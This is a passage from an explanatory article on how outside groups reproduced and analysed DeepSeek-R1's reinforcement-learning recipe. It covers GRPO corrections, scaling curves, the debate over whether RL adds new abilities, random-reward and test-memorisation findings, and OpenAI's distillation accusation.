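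Two of Zeng and colleagues' results bear on DeepSeek's choices. R1-Zero earned part of its reward for using the right format. When they penalised answers that were not in a box, Llama 3.1 8B optimised for the format so heavily that it failed to learn the mathematics. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which could follow the format from the start, did worse later in training. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral Small on ordinary instruction data before reinforcement learning. The longer they fine-tuned it, the worse the final model became, and its average fell from 49.6% with no fine-tuning to 33.5% with 2,000 steps. R1's cold start used long chains of thought instead, so this result doesn't count against it.

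DeepSeek claimed that reinforcement learning brings "significant further gains" to a distilled model, but published no scores for this. DeepScaleR tested the claim on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning and lengthening the permitted answers in stages, and raised its AIME score from 28.9% to 43.1%. Ji and colleagues reached 42.3% from the same starting point by moving from moderately difficult to very difficult problems. Both results confirm the claim, at least for the smallest model.

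### Why plain GRPO reached only 30%

Yu and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with GRPO as published. On Qwen2.5-32B it reached 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result with the same base model. They suspected that the R1 preprint had left out critical details. They then made five changes, one on top of another:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
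| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore attempts that were cut off | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Use only groups with mixed results (complete DAPO) | 50% |
| DeepSeek's run, for comparison | 47% |

Training sets a maximum length for each attempt, and an attempt that reaches it is cut off before giving a final answer. Plain GRPO scores that attempt as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and only needed more length. Leaving such attempts out of the update removed this noise from the reward and made training more stable.

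Yu and colleagues found that their model's choices quickly became less varied during training, until its attempts at some questions were almost identical. They attributed this to clipping. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the update stops pushing it up. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so it has no effect. Clipping therefore holds back the unlikely choices that might lead a model to a new approach. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it could drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. If ten successive batches each push the 1% token to its upper limit, its probability reaches 6.2% under the old rule and 11.8% under the new one.

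A gradual length penalty discourages long attempts before they reach the maximum of 20,480 tokens. Attempts of up to 16,384 tokens are not penalized. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly to −1 at the maximum, so an attempt of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts, so a token in a long attempt counted for less than one in a short attempt. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which gives every token equal weight. This added only one point to the score, but the team kept it because it made training more stable.

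**Groups with mixed results.** If all 16 attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from them. As the model improves, more groups are entirely right, so each batch contains less to learn from. DAPO discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This change brought the largest gain, eight points. It requires more attempts per batch, but the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score, so training did not take longer.

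The order of the changes may affect how much each appears to contribute, and three of the five gains are smaller than the value of one AIME problem. The total gain of 20 points is convincing, but the lead over DeepSeek is about one problem.

The team also rewrote problems in the data so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without error. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version gives the form *k* − *m*√*n*, and the answer is *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19.

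Part of the gap may come from the clipping limit, which DeepSeek later disclosed in the supplement to its Nature paper. DeepSeek set the limit to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, far above the 0.2 in most open implementations. If it used a similarly high limit for its Qwen run, it avoided the problem that Yu and colleagues had to fix.

### Two biases in the formula

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's formula gives some attempts and some questions extra weight for no good reason. They proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

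The first bias comes from dividing by the length of the response. In the earlier example with four attempts at adding the primes below 20, the correct attempt had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The original formula spreads that advantage over the tokens of the attempt:

| Attempt | 200 tokens long | 2,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0087 per token | +0.00087 per token |
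| Wrong | −0.0029 per token | −0.00029 per token |

Training reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, which favours brevity. But it also penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, which encourages longer answers when the model is going to fail. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of by the answer's length.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a group with a share *p* of correct attempts, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out. It is small when nearly all attempts are wrong or nearly all are right, and dividing by a small number gives a large result. For 16 attempts:

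| Correct attempts | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct attempt in GRPO | In Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.242 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A lone success thus counts almost four times as much as one of eight successes in GRPO, but less than twice as much in Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says GRPO gives the most weight to questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, and very little to evenly split ones. That is true of single attempts but not of whole questions. The absolute values of all 16 advantages add up to 7.75 for a question with one success and 16 for a question with eight. Without the division, the totals are 1.9 and 8. The division therefore roughly doubles the relative weight of the question with one success, but the evenly split question still has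 more influence.

For large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the update by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. This factor is the slope of 2 arcsin √*p*, so GRPO maximises that quantity instead of *p*, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits to an earlier study. The curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO gives more weight to progress on very hard and very easy questions. That is a bias if the goal is average accuracy, but a developer who cares most about rare successes on hard problems might want it.

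Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing but Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter. Accuracy was similar, so the correction saves tokens but doesn't make the model noticeably better at mathematics. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, it isn't clear from this comparison how much harm dividing by the standard deviation does by itself.

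Some of the growth in response length in runs like R1-Zero's therefore comes from the formula, although DeepSeek had presented it as the model learning to think for longer. The formula doesn't account for all of the growth, because responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the model was improving. Liu and colleagues found the same bias in five open implementations of PPO, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. These implementations divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

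Researchers still disagree about how to weight long responses. Yu and colleagues found that averaging within each attempt let length grow in an unhealthy way, and that weighting every token equally fixed this. Tang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Equal token weights helped a base model learn to write longer chains but later made the chains grow without bound, so the team went back to averaging within each attempt. A likely reason for the conflict is that equal token weights give long attempts more influence, whether they are right or wrong. This discourages length if most long attempts are rambling and wrong, and encourages it if most are right.

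### Similar results from other algorithms

Despite the many repairs to GRPO, R1's success may not have depended on getting that particular algorithm right. Early evidence comes from Kimi k1.5, which Moonshot AI described in the same month that DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot trained it with a variant of online mirror descent and used no value model, process reward model or tree search. It scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8%.

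DeepSeek and Moonshot worked separately, which makes the agreement more impressive, but their algorithms are related. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot compared each attempt with the average for the same question. It didn't divide by the standard deviation, and it used a different penalty to keep each update small. Kimi k1.5 therefore shows that GRPO's exact formula isn't necessary, but not that training works without comparing attempts in a group. Moonshot also did some fine-tuning on long chains of thought before reinforcement learning, so the model is comparable to R1 rather than R1-Zero. Outsiders could not examine it because Moonshot did not release its weights.

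Open-Reasoner-Zero fills most of these gaps. Hu and colleagues started directly from a base model and used PPO instead of GRPO. Like DeepSeek in its own comparison, they found that PPO's λ setting must be 1 instead of the usual 0.95. With 0.95, the reward rose slowly and unsteadily. Zeng and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found similar final accuracy, with GRPO slightly ahead.

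All these successes had a checkable reward, a capable base model and suitable problems. The choice of algorithm affected the cost and stability of training more than whether it worked.

### ScaleRL and OpenAI's unlabelled curve

OpenAI's plot for o1 showed accuracy rising with training compute but had no numbers on the compute axis. In October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri and colleagues, presented a similar curve with the compute labelled. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on older chips for the final runs of R1-Zero and R1, including creating the fine-tuning data.

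They fitted the average reward, *R*, to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the reward at the start, *A* is the ceiling that the reward approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* determines how quickly the reward approaches the ceiling. The formula separates the speed of learning from the ceiling, which are easy to confuse in short experiments. A recipe with a high *B* may learn faster at first but level off at a lower reward than another recipe.

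With this method, Khatri and colleagues chose a combination of existing techniques that they call ScaleRL. Their prediction of its performance in a run of 100,000 chip-hours closely matched the result. ScaleRL's estimated ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of four other recipes, including versions of DeepSeek's GRPO and of DAPO. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a later revision, adds that model size had the largest effect. A large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Longer responses and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

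The curve makes OpenAI's straight line easier to interpret. Suppose *B* is 0.5. The model then makes this share of its total gain:

| Compute, relative to *C*<sub>mid</sub> | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.32 | 36% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3.2 | 64% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

Over the hundredfold range from 0.1 to 10, the steps are 12, 14, 14 and 12 points, which would look almost straight on a logarithmic axis. The next tenfold increase adds 15 points, and the one after that adds only six. OpenAI's training plot also covered a hundredfold range, with accuracy rising from about 33% to 66%. That plot fits the middle of such a curve as well as it fits a line that keeps rising, so it can't be used to locate a ceiling.

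OpenAI plotted scores on AIME, an exam separate from the training problems, whereas Khatri and colleagues measured reward on problems held back from the collection they trained on. The held-back problems give a smoother curve but weaker evidence about performance on anything outside that collection. Yu and colleagues had already warned that the final reward on training problems was often a poor guide to accuracy on a separate test.

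According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ceiling usually becomes visible only with far more compute than most groups can afford, so several research teams in 2026 fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI's plot had suggested. The straight line and the flattening curve both fit the observed data very well. In mathematics, both also gave reliable predictions for up to twice the compute, but their predictions for programming and planning were less dependable. Such predictions are useful for planning the next run, but they can't settle how much reinforcement learning can eventually improve a model.

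### Olmo 3 and the trillion-parameter run

Most of the reproductions made public only the reinforcement-learning stage. Their base models came from companies that had not released the pretraining data. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with their pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, reinforcement-learning problems, training code and many intermediate versions.

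Olmo 3 Think went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. By then the corrections had become standard practice. The institute started from GRPO, removed groups whose attempts all scored the same, refilled the batch, weighted tokens equally and raised the upper clipping limit. It also left out both the penalty for drifting from a reference model and the division by the standard deviation. In December it released Olmo 3.1 Think, after continuing the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning for about three more weeks.

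The institute also trained the smaller base model by reinforcement learning alone. This is useful because anyone can search that model's pretraining text for worked solutions or leaked test problems. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen2.5, which most of the earlier projects used. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 mathematics models were pretrained on questions joined to their answers.

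Even this recipe relies on other developers' reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which generated many of its fine-tuning examples. Outsiders can inspect those examples but can't trace how the models that generated them learned to reason.

The open projects were also much smaller than R1, but in July 2026 Tang and colleagues, at Renmin University, two other universities and the Chinese company Ant Group, reported a run that was larger. They applied R1-Zero's approach to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token, on 320 Nvidia H200 chips. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. It scored 84.2% on the 2026 exams. A model with 104 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 71.2% on the 2024 exams and 65.3% on the 2026 exams.

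This is the strongest evidence that R1-Zero's result didn't depend on DeepSeek's particular model or software. It isn't an exact repetition, though, because the base model was newer and may have been trained on other models' reasoning traces from the web. In later stages, the answers also became too varied to check with fixed rules, so another language model compared them with the reference answers.

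The run also exposed a rounding problem that matters more at this scale. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and calculate updates with another. Rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even with identical parameters, so the ratio that GRPO uses to limit each update is wrong from the start. In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, training with the standard ratio collapsed within 800 steps. Tang and colleagues kept training stable by comparing the updating program's probability directly with the generating program's. They also used more precise arithmetic in the two places where small errors grow fastest.

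In 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and Hu and colleagues got their best results without it. But when Tang and colleagues removed it from the first stage of training, the gap between the two programs widened until the reward crashed. They could drop it safely only in the second stage, after fine-tuning the base model on the first-stage model's shortest correct answers. The penalty may matter less for Open-Reasoner-Zero because that project updated the model only once after each round of sampling, so it always trained on attempts from the current model.

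Tang and colleagues also compared four algorithms on the smaller model. The model learned faster with DAPO than with GRPO, and faster still with CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax. CISPO limits a token's weight but still learns from tokens that clipping would ignore. The faster the algorithm, the less stable it was. Khatri and colleagues had chosen CISPO for ScaleRL.

*Ring-Zero* gives the run's settings and lessons but does not list training data or code among its contributions, so it is not a fully open recipe like Olmo 3. Olmo 3 lets outsiders follow every stage of training at up to 32 billion parameters, while the evidence at R1's scale comes from companies' descriptions of their own runs.

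DeepSeek has not released R1's data, reward models or training code, so nobody can rebuild R1 itself or confirm the $294,000 cost. A group with enough chips could follow the description with its own data, but this would produce a similar model without verifying DeepSeek's. Outside groups have also examined the stages that turned R1-Zero's approach into a general assistant less closely than the reinforcement learning on mathematics. Almost all of these projects chose mathematics because its answers are the easiest to check.

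## What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

The reproductions confirmed that reinforcement learning raises a base model's scores, but they did not establish why. The model may learn to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only become more reliable on problems it could already solve once in many attempts.

Outsiders couldn't test what reinforcement learning added to o1, because the test requires the base model as well as the trained one. When the weights of both are public, anyone with enough chips can give the two models the same problems and sample hundreds of answers from each.

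### One attempt against many

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models from SimpleRL-Zoo, DAPO and several other projects. With one attempt per problem, the trained models beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

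A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none. If *p* is the success rate on a problem, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which gives:

| Attempts | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
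|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 15% | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is the better choice for getting a single answer, and the base model is better only if the user can run it many times and recognise the correct answer.

Training can make the model lose its ability to solve problem B without ever penalising a correct solution to it. At a 2% success rate, all 16 attempts in a group fail 72% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from the problem. Meanwhile, training on problem A keeps reinforcing the habits that suit A, which may make the model less likely to try the unusual approach that B needs.

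The success rates that Yue and colleagues measured fit this pattern. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more problems also had a rate of zero. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might also reach the correct number by luck, so the team read the chains of thought for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

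Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that all the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models. They had less evidence for this. They found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers as high a probability as the answers it tends to write itself, but they checked only two AIME problems. The largest model in their main tests was also about a twentieth the size of R1-Zero.

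By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model performed well above its base model no matter how many attempts both were given, presumably because the teacher model's examples contained approaches that the base model would almost never have tried.

### Longer training and harder problems

In response, the ProRL project (May 2025) trained models for longer and on more varied tasks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises this side's argument that a model given unfamiliar tasks and enough time can discover new solutions and reinforce them. This doesn't contradict the measurements by Yue and colleagues, who limited their claim to current methods and left open whether a model with more training would eventually surpass its base model.

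A 2026 experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, reported in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, challenges that interpretation of the measurements. They point out that a model that solves a problem even once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied. Overall pass@256 may therefore fall even if the model has learned to solve some new problems.

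They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, although the model lost a larger number that it had been able to solve. The team then designed a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes in eight attempts. A problem with no success gets about three times the weight of a problem with one, and a problem with four or more gets none:

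| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

GRPO reproduces the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, but the new method avoids it. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, at least for this model and training set. The evidence for new ability is weaker, because the lead over the base model on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, and 256 failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

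The method also works on problems the model hasn't solved mainly by making failed attempts less probable. This can make other attempts more probable, including correct ones that were already possible but very rare, without showing the model a solution.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, if the problems come in a suitable order. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before this training, the model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

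*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026) may explain why the results depend so much on the choice of problems. It reports that a model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts. The researchers could calculate the required number before training, and it held for several model sizes and GRPO variants.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete it about 60% of the time. The model could already do every step, but its users would see a new ability. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make rare successes dependable, and it can extend a model's range where the model already succeeds occasionally.

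### Self-correction before training

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's "aha moment" as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider its work. Less than three weeks after R1's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues questioned this in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025). Other researchers had reported aha moments in small reproductions, but the base models they used already wrote in a self-correcting style before reinforcement learning.

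The team then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. Its answers to 500 mathematics questions also included passages where it reconsidered its reasoning. In one answer it wrote, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

R1-Zero reconsidered its answers more often than its base model did, so DeepSeek's counts of reflection words may well show a real change. But the base model already reflected on its answers, and reinforcement learning made it do so more often. Self-reflection also didn't reliably improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each of a set of questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it for nearly half the questions.

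*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changes of approach in the middle of a chain are rare and generally go with lower accuracy. This may be because models change approach more often on problems they would fail anyway. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw more direct harm while repeating DAPO's training. The model reached a correct result, reflected on it needlessly and changed it to a wrong one, which the team calls the "Oops Moment".

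How often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning has taught it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

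By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In Olmo 3, the word became common during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining to which the developers had added such traces. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

### The habits that predict improvement

Self-correction may still matter during training, even if it doesn't reliably improve a finished model's answers. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two models with 3 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama. The models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

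Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. The team looked for four habits in their answers:

- checking intermediate results
- abandoning an approach that fails
- dividing the problem into smaller goals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four habits far more often before training, especially the first two. To test whether this caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers. With examples containing meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

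Because the team changed the habits deliberately, the experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of two model families would be. It also helps explain why a cold start like R1's can be useful, because the examples can supply habits for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Gandhi and colleagues call the habits necessary, but that claim is harder to establish with two small models and one game.

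### Rewards at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward with worse and worse substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
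| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all attempts, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Models from the Llama and OLMo families barely improved with random rewards, or got worse.

A random reward favours no attempt over another, so its effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the fact that they don't to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. A token that is already very likely can't rise enough to reach the upper limit, so clipping blocks only updates that would make it less likely. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, which reinforces the model's most common behaviour.

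Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models.

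Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench problems published after Qwen2.5's release, the rate was zero for both models. The researchers then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have seen. It improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

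The memorisation is hard to dispute, but it may not explain the whole gain, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty, and a habit of writing code may help less with long arithmetic. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) denies that contamination explains its own results with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey that calls the question open, reports that a third group of researchers considers the clipping effect too small to matter and has found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the prompt also affects the outcome. Random rewards had a very different effect on an OLMo model when a mathematics instruction accompanied meaningless text than when the text stood alone.

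Part of the gain may not come from learning. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt template but 69.0% with no template. Training with random rewards brought the score to 70.8%, so training may largely have made up for an unsuitable prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined the baselines in several such papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat what careful prompting achieves without training.

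### Which reproductions this puts in doubt

The most doubtful claims are that Qwen2.5-Math can learn from a single example or from the majority vote among its own answers. Two such methods usually failed when Shao and colleagues tried them on other model families.

Among the reproductions of R1-Zero, the one by Liu and colleagues is at the greatest risk of having a score inflated by memorization, because it used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported its main score on AIME 2024. Random rewards raised that model's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by only 15.3. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general model Qwen2.5-32B, which Wu and colleagues did not test. The 7-billion-parameter version of that model could complete four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given the first 60% of each, so memorization may have inflated those projects' scores too. Their comparisons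 between training recipes are more reliable, since every version started from the same base model.

TinyZero's developers reported that a small model had learned to correct itself, but Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen already did this before reinforcement learning. This weakness is different from test leakage, which did not affect TinyZero's puzzles.

Evidence that correct rewards improve reasoning also comes from models other than Qwen. SimpleRL-Zoo improved Llama and Mistral models, and Kou and colleagues measured a rise from 21.4% to 75.8% on MATH-500 for SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Mistral Small. R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek's own base model. The tests of Qwen don't establish whether DeepSeek's base model had memorised any exam problems, but the finished R1 also did well on the 2025 AIME, which was held after R1 was trained.

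## Whether DeepSeek rediscovered or copied OpenAI's method

By 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, OpenAI had publicly suggested that DeepSeek copied from it. Copying could mean that DeepSeek took the idea of a reasoning model from the o1 announcement, trained R1 on text written by OpenAI's models, or ended up with the same method as o1. Each claim could be true without the others and needs different evidence. The record suggests that the announcement influenced DeepSeek, that R1's reasoning did not depend on OpenAI's outputs, and that the two methods share a core but have real differences.

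### Where the idea came from

But that same week, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on an "o1-level reasoning model" and wrote that its paper showed the company had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

Chen's remark is better evidence that the two methods overlap than that DeepSeek found its method independently. He knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and could compare that with the method in DeepSeek's paper. But he could not see DeepSeek's internal work, and a paper can't show where a team got its idea.

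OpenAI was clearly first. Its early results with RLSlow date from mid-2023, but it did not describe the project publicly until 2026, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have learned from it. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and had already used it to improve a model's mathematics. But that model, DeepSeekMath, still differed greatly from R1 because its training used a trained reward model and short attempts.

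DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. A company that already had the algorithm and the software could have done it that quickly. R1-Zero's final training run, on a very large model, took only 198 hours. The dates are consistent with DeepSeek either turning to this work after o1-preview came out in September or having already done most of it by then.

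One sentence in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* could settle whether DeepSeek rediscovered or copied OpenAI's method, but it is ambiguous. DeepSeek writes that it "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1. If "prior" refers to the experiments, DeepSeek was already running long reinforcement learning from a base model before OpenAI announced o1. If it refers to the model's release, the sentence doesn't date DeepSeek's work. The second reading seems likelier, because DeepSeek's stated purpose was to use a base model that had not seen any reasoning traces, and only the model's release date matters for that. DeepSeek did some of the testing after o1's launch, since the results include the 2025 AIME.

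In June 2026 an OpenAI employee asked how much value the o1 post had given away, and others replied that the component techniques were already public. STaR had indeed shown in 2022 how a model could learn from its own correct solutions, and GRPO had been public for months before the post. But this literature did not establish which techniques to scale up, and in autumn 2024 outsiders who knew it still disagreed about whether o1 relied on tree search, process rewards or rewards for final answers alone.

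OpenAI's announcement of o1 narrowed the range of methods other labs had to consider. OpenAI named reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, showed accuracy rising over a hundredfold range of compute, and published eight examples of the resulting text. The most valuable disclosure was probably that the approach worked, because this made it easier to justify months of experiments, including failed ones. DeepSeek calls o1 the first reasoning model. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November and Moonshot described Kimi k1.5 in January, so it is very likely that at least one of the three companies, counting DeepSeek, was reacting to o1.

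### The accusation about outputs

According to the technology site BGR, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation, which it believed was done by DeepSeek. Distilling OpenAI's models to train a rival would break its terms of service. Nolan reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further and said DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model. AP News noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence.

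DeepSeek's AI surprised early testers by identifying itself as ChatGPT, which was the one clue outsiders had of their own. This shows that text from ChatGPT was in the training data, but not that anyone at DeepSeek had collected it on purpose. People had been posting ChatGPT's answers on the web for two years, and a model trained on those pages could pick up the name.

DeepSeek responded during the peer review of its Nature article, and its responses became public with the article in September 2025. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the supplement, DeepSeek writes that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding any synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which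 the base model may have learned indirectly. It also says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but he thought the replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

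The denial covers only reasoning examples, not every way R1 might have drawn on OpenAI's models. The passage about web pages and e-books covers the base model, and neither statement covers the general examples that DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning data for R1. A developer can also use a rival's model without imitating its answers, for instance to grade attempts or clean up data. DeepSeek's paper describes using V3 for those jobs, but outsiders can't check this because DeepSeek has not published the data.

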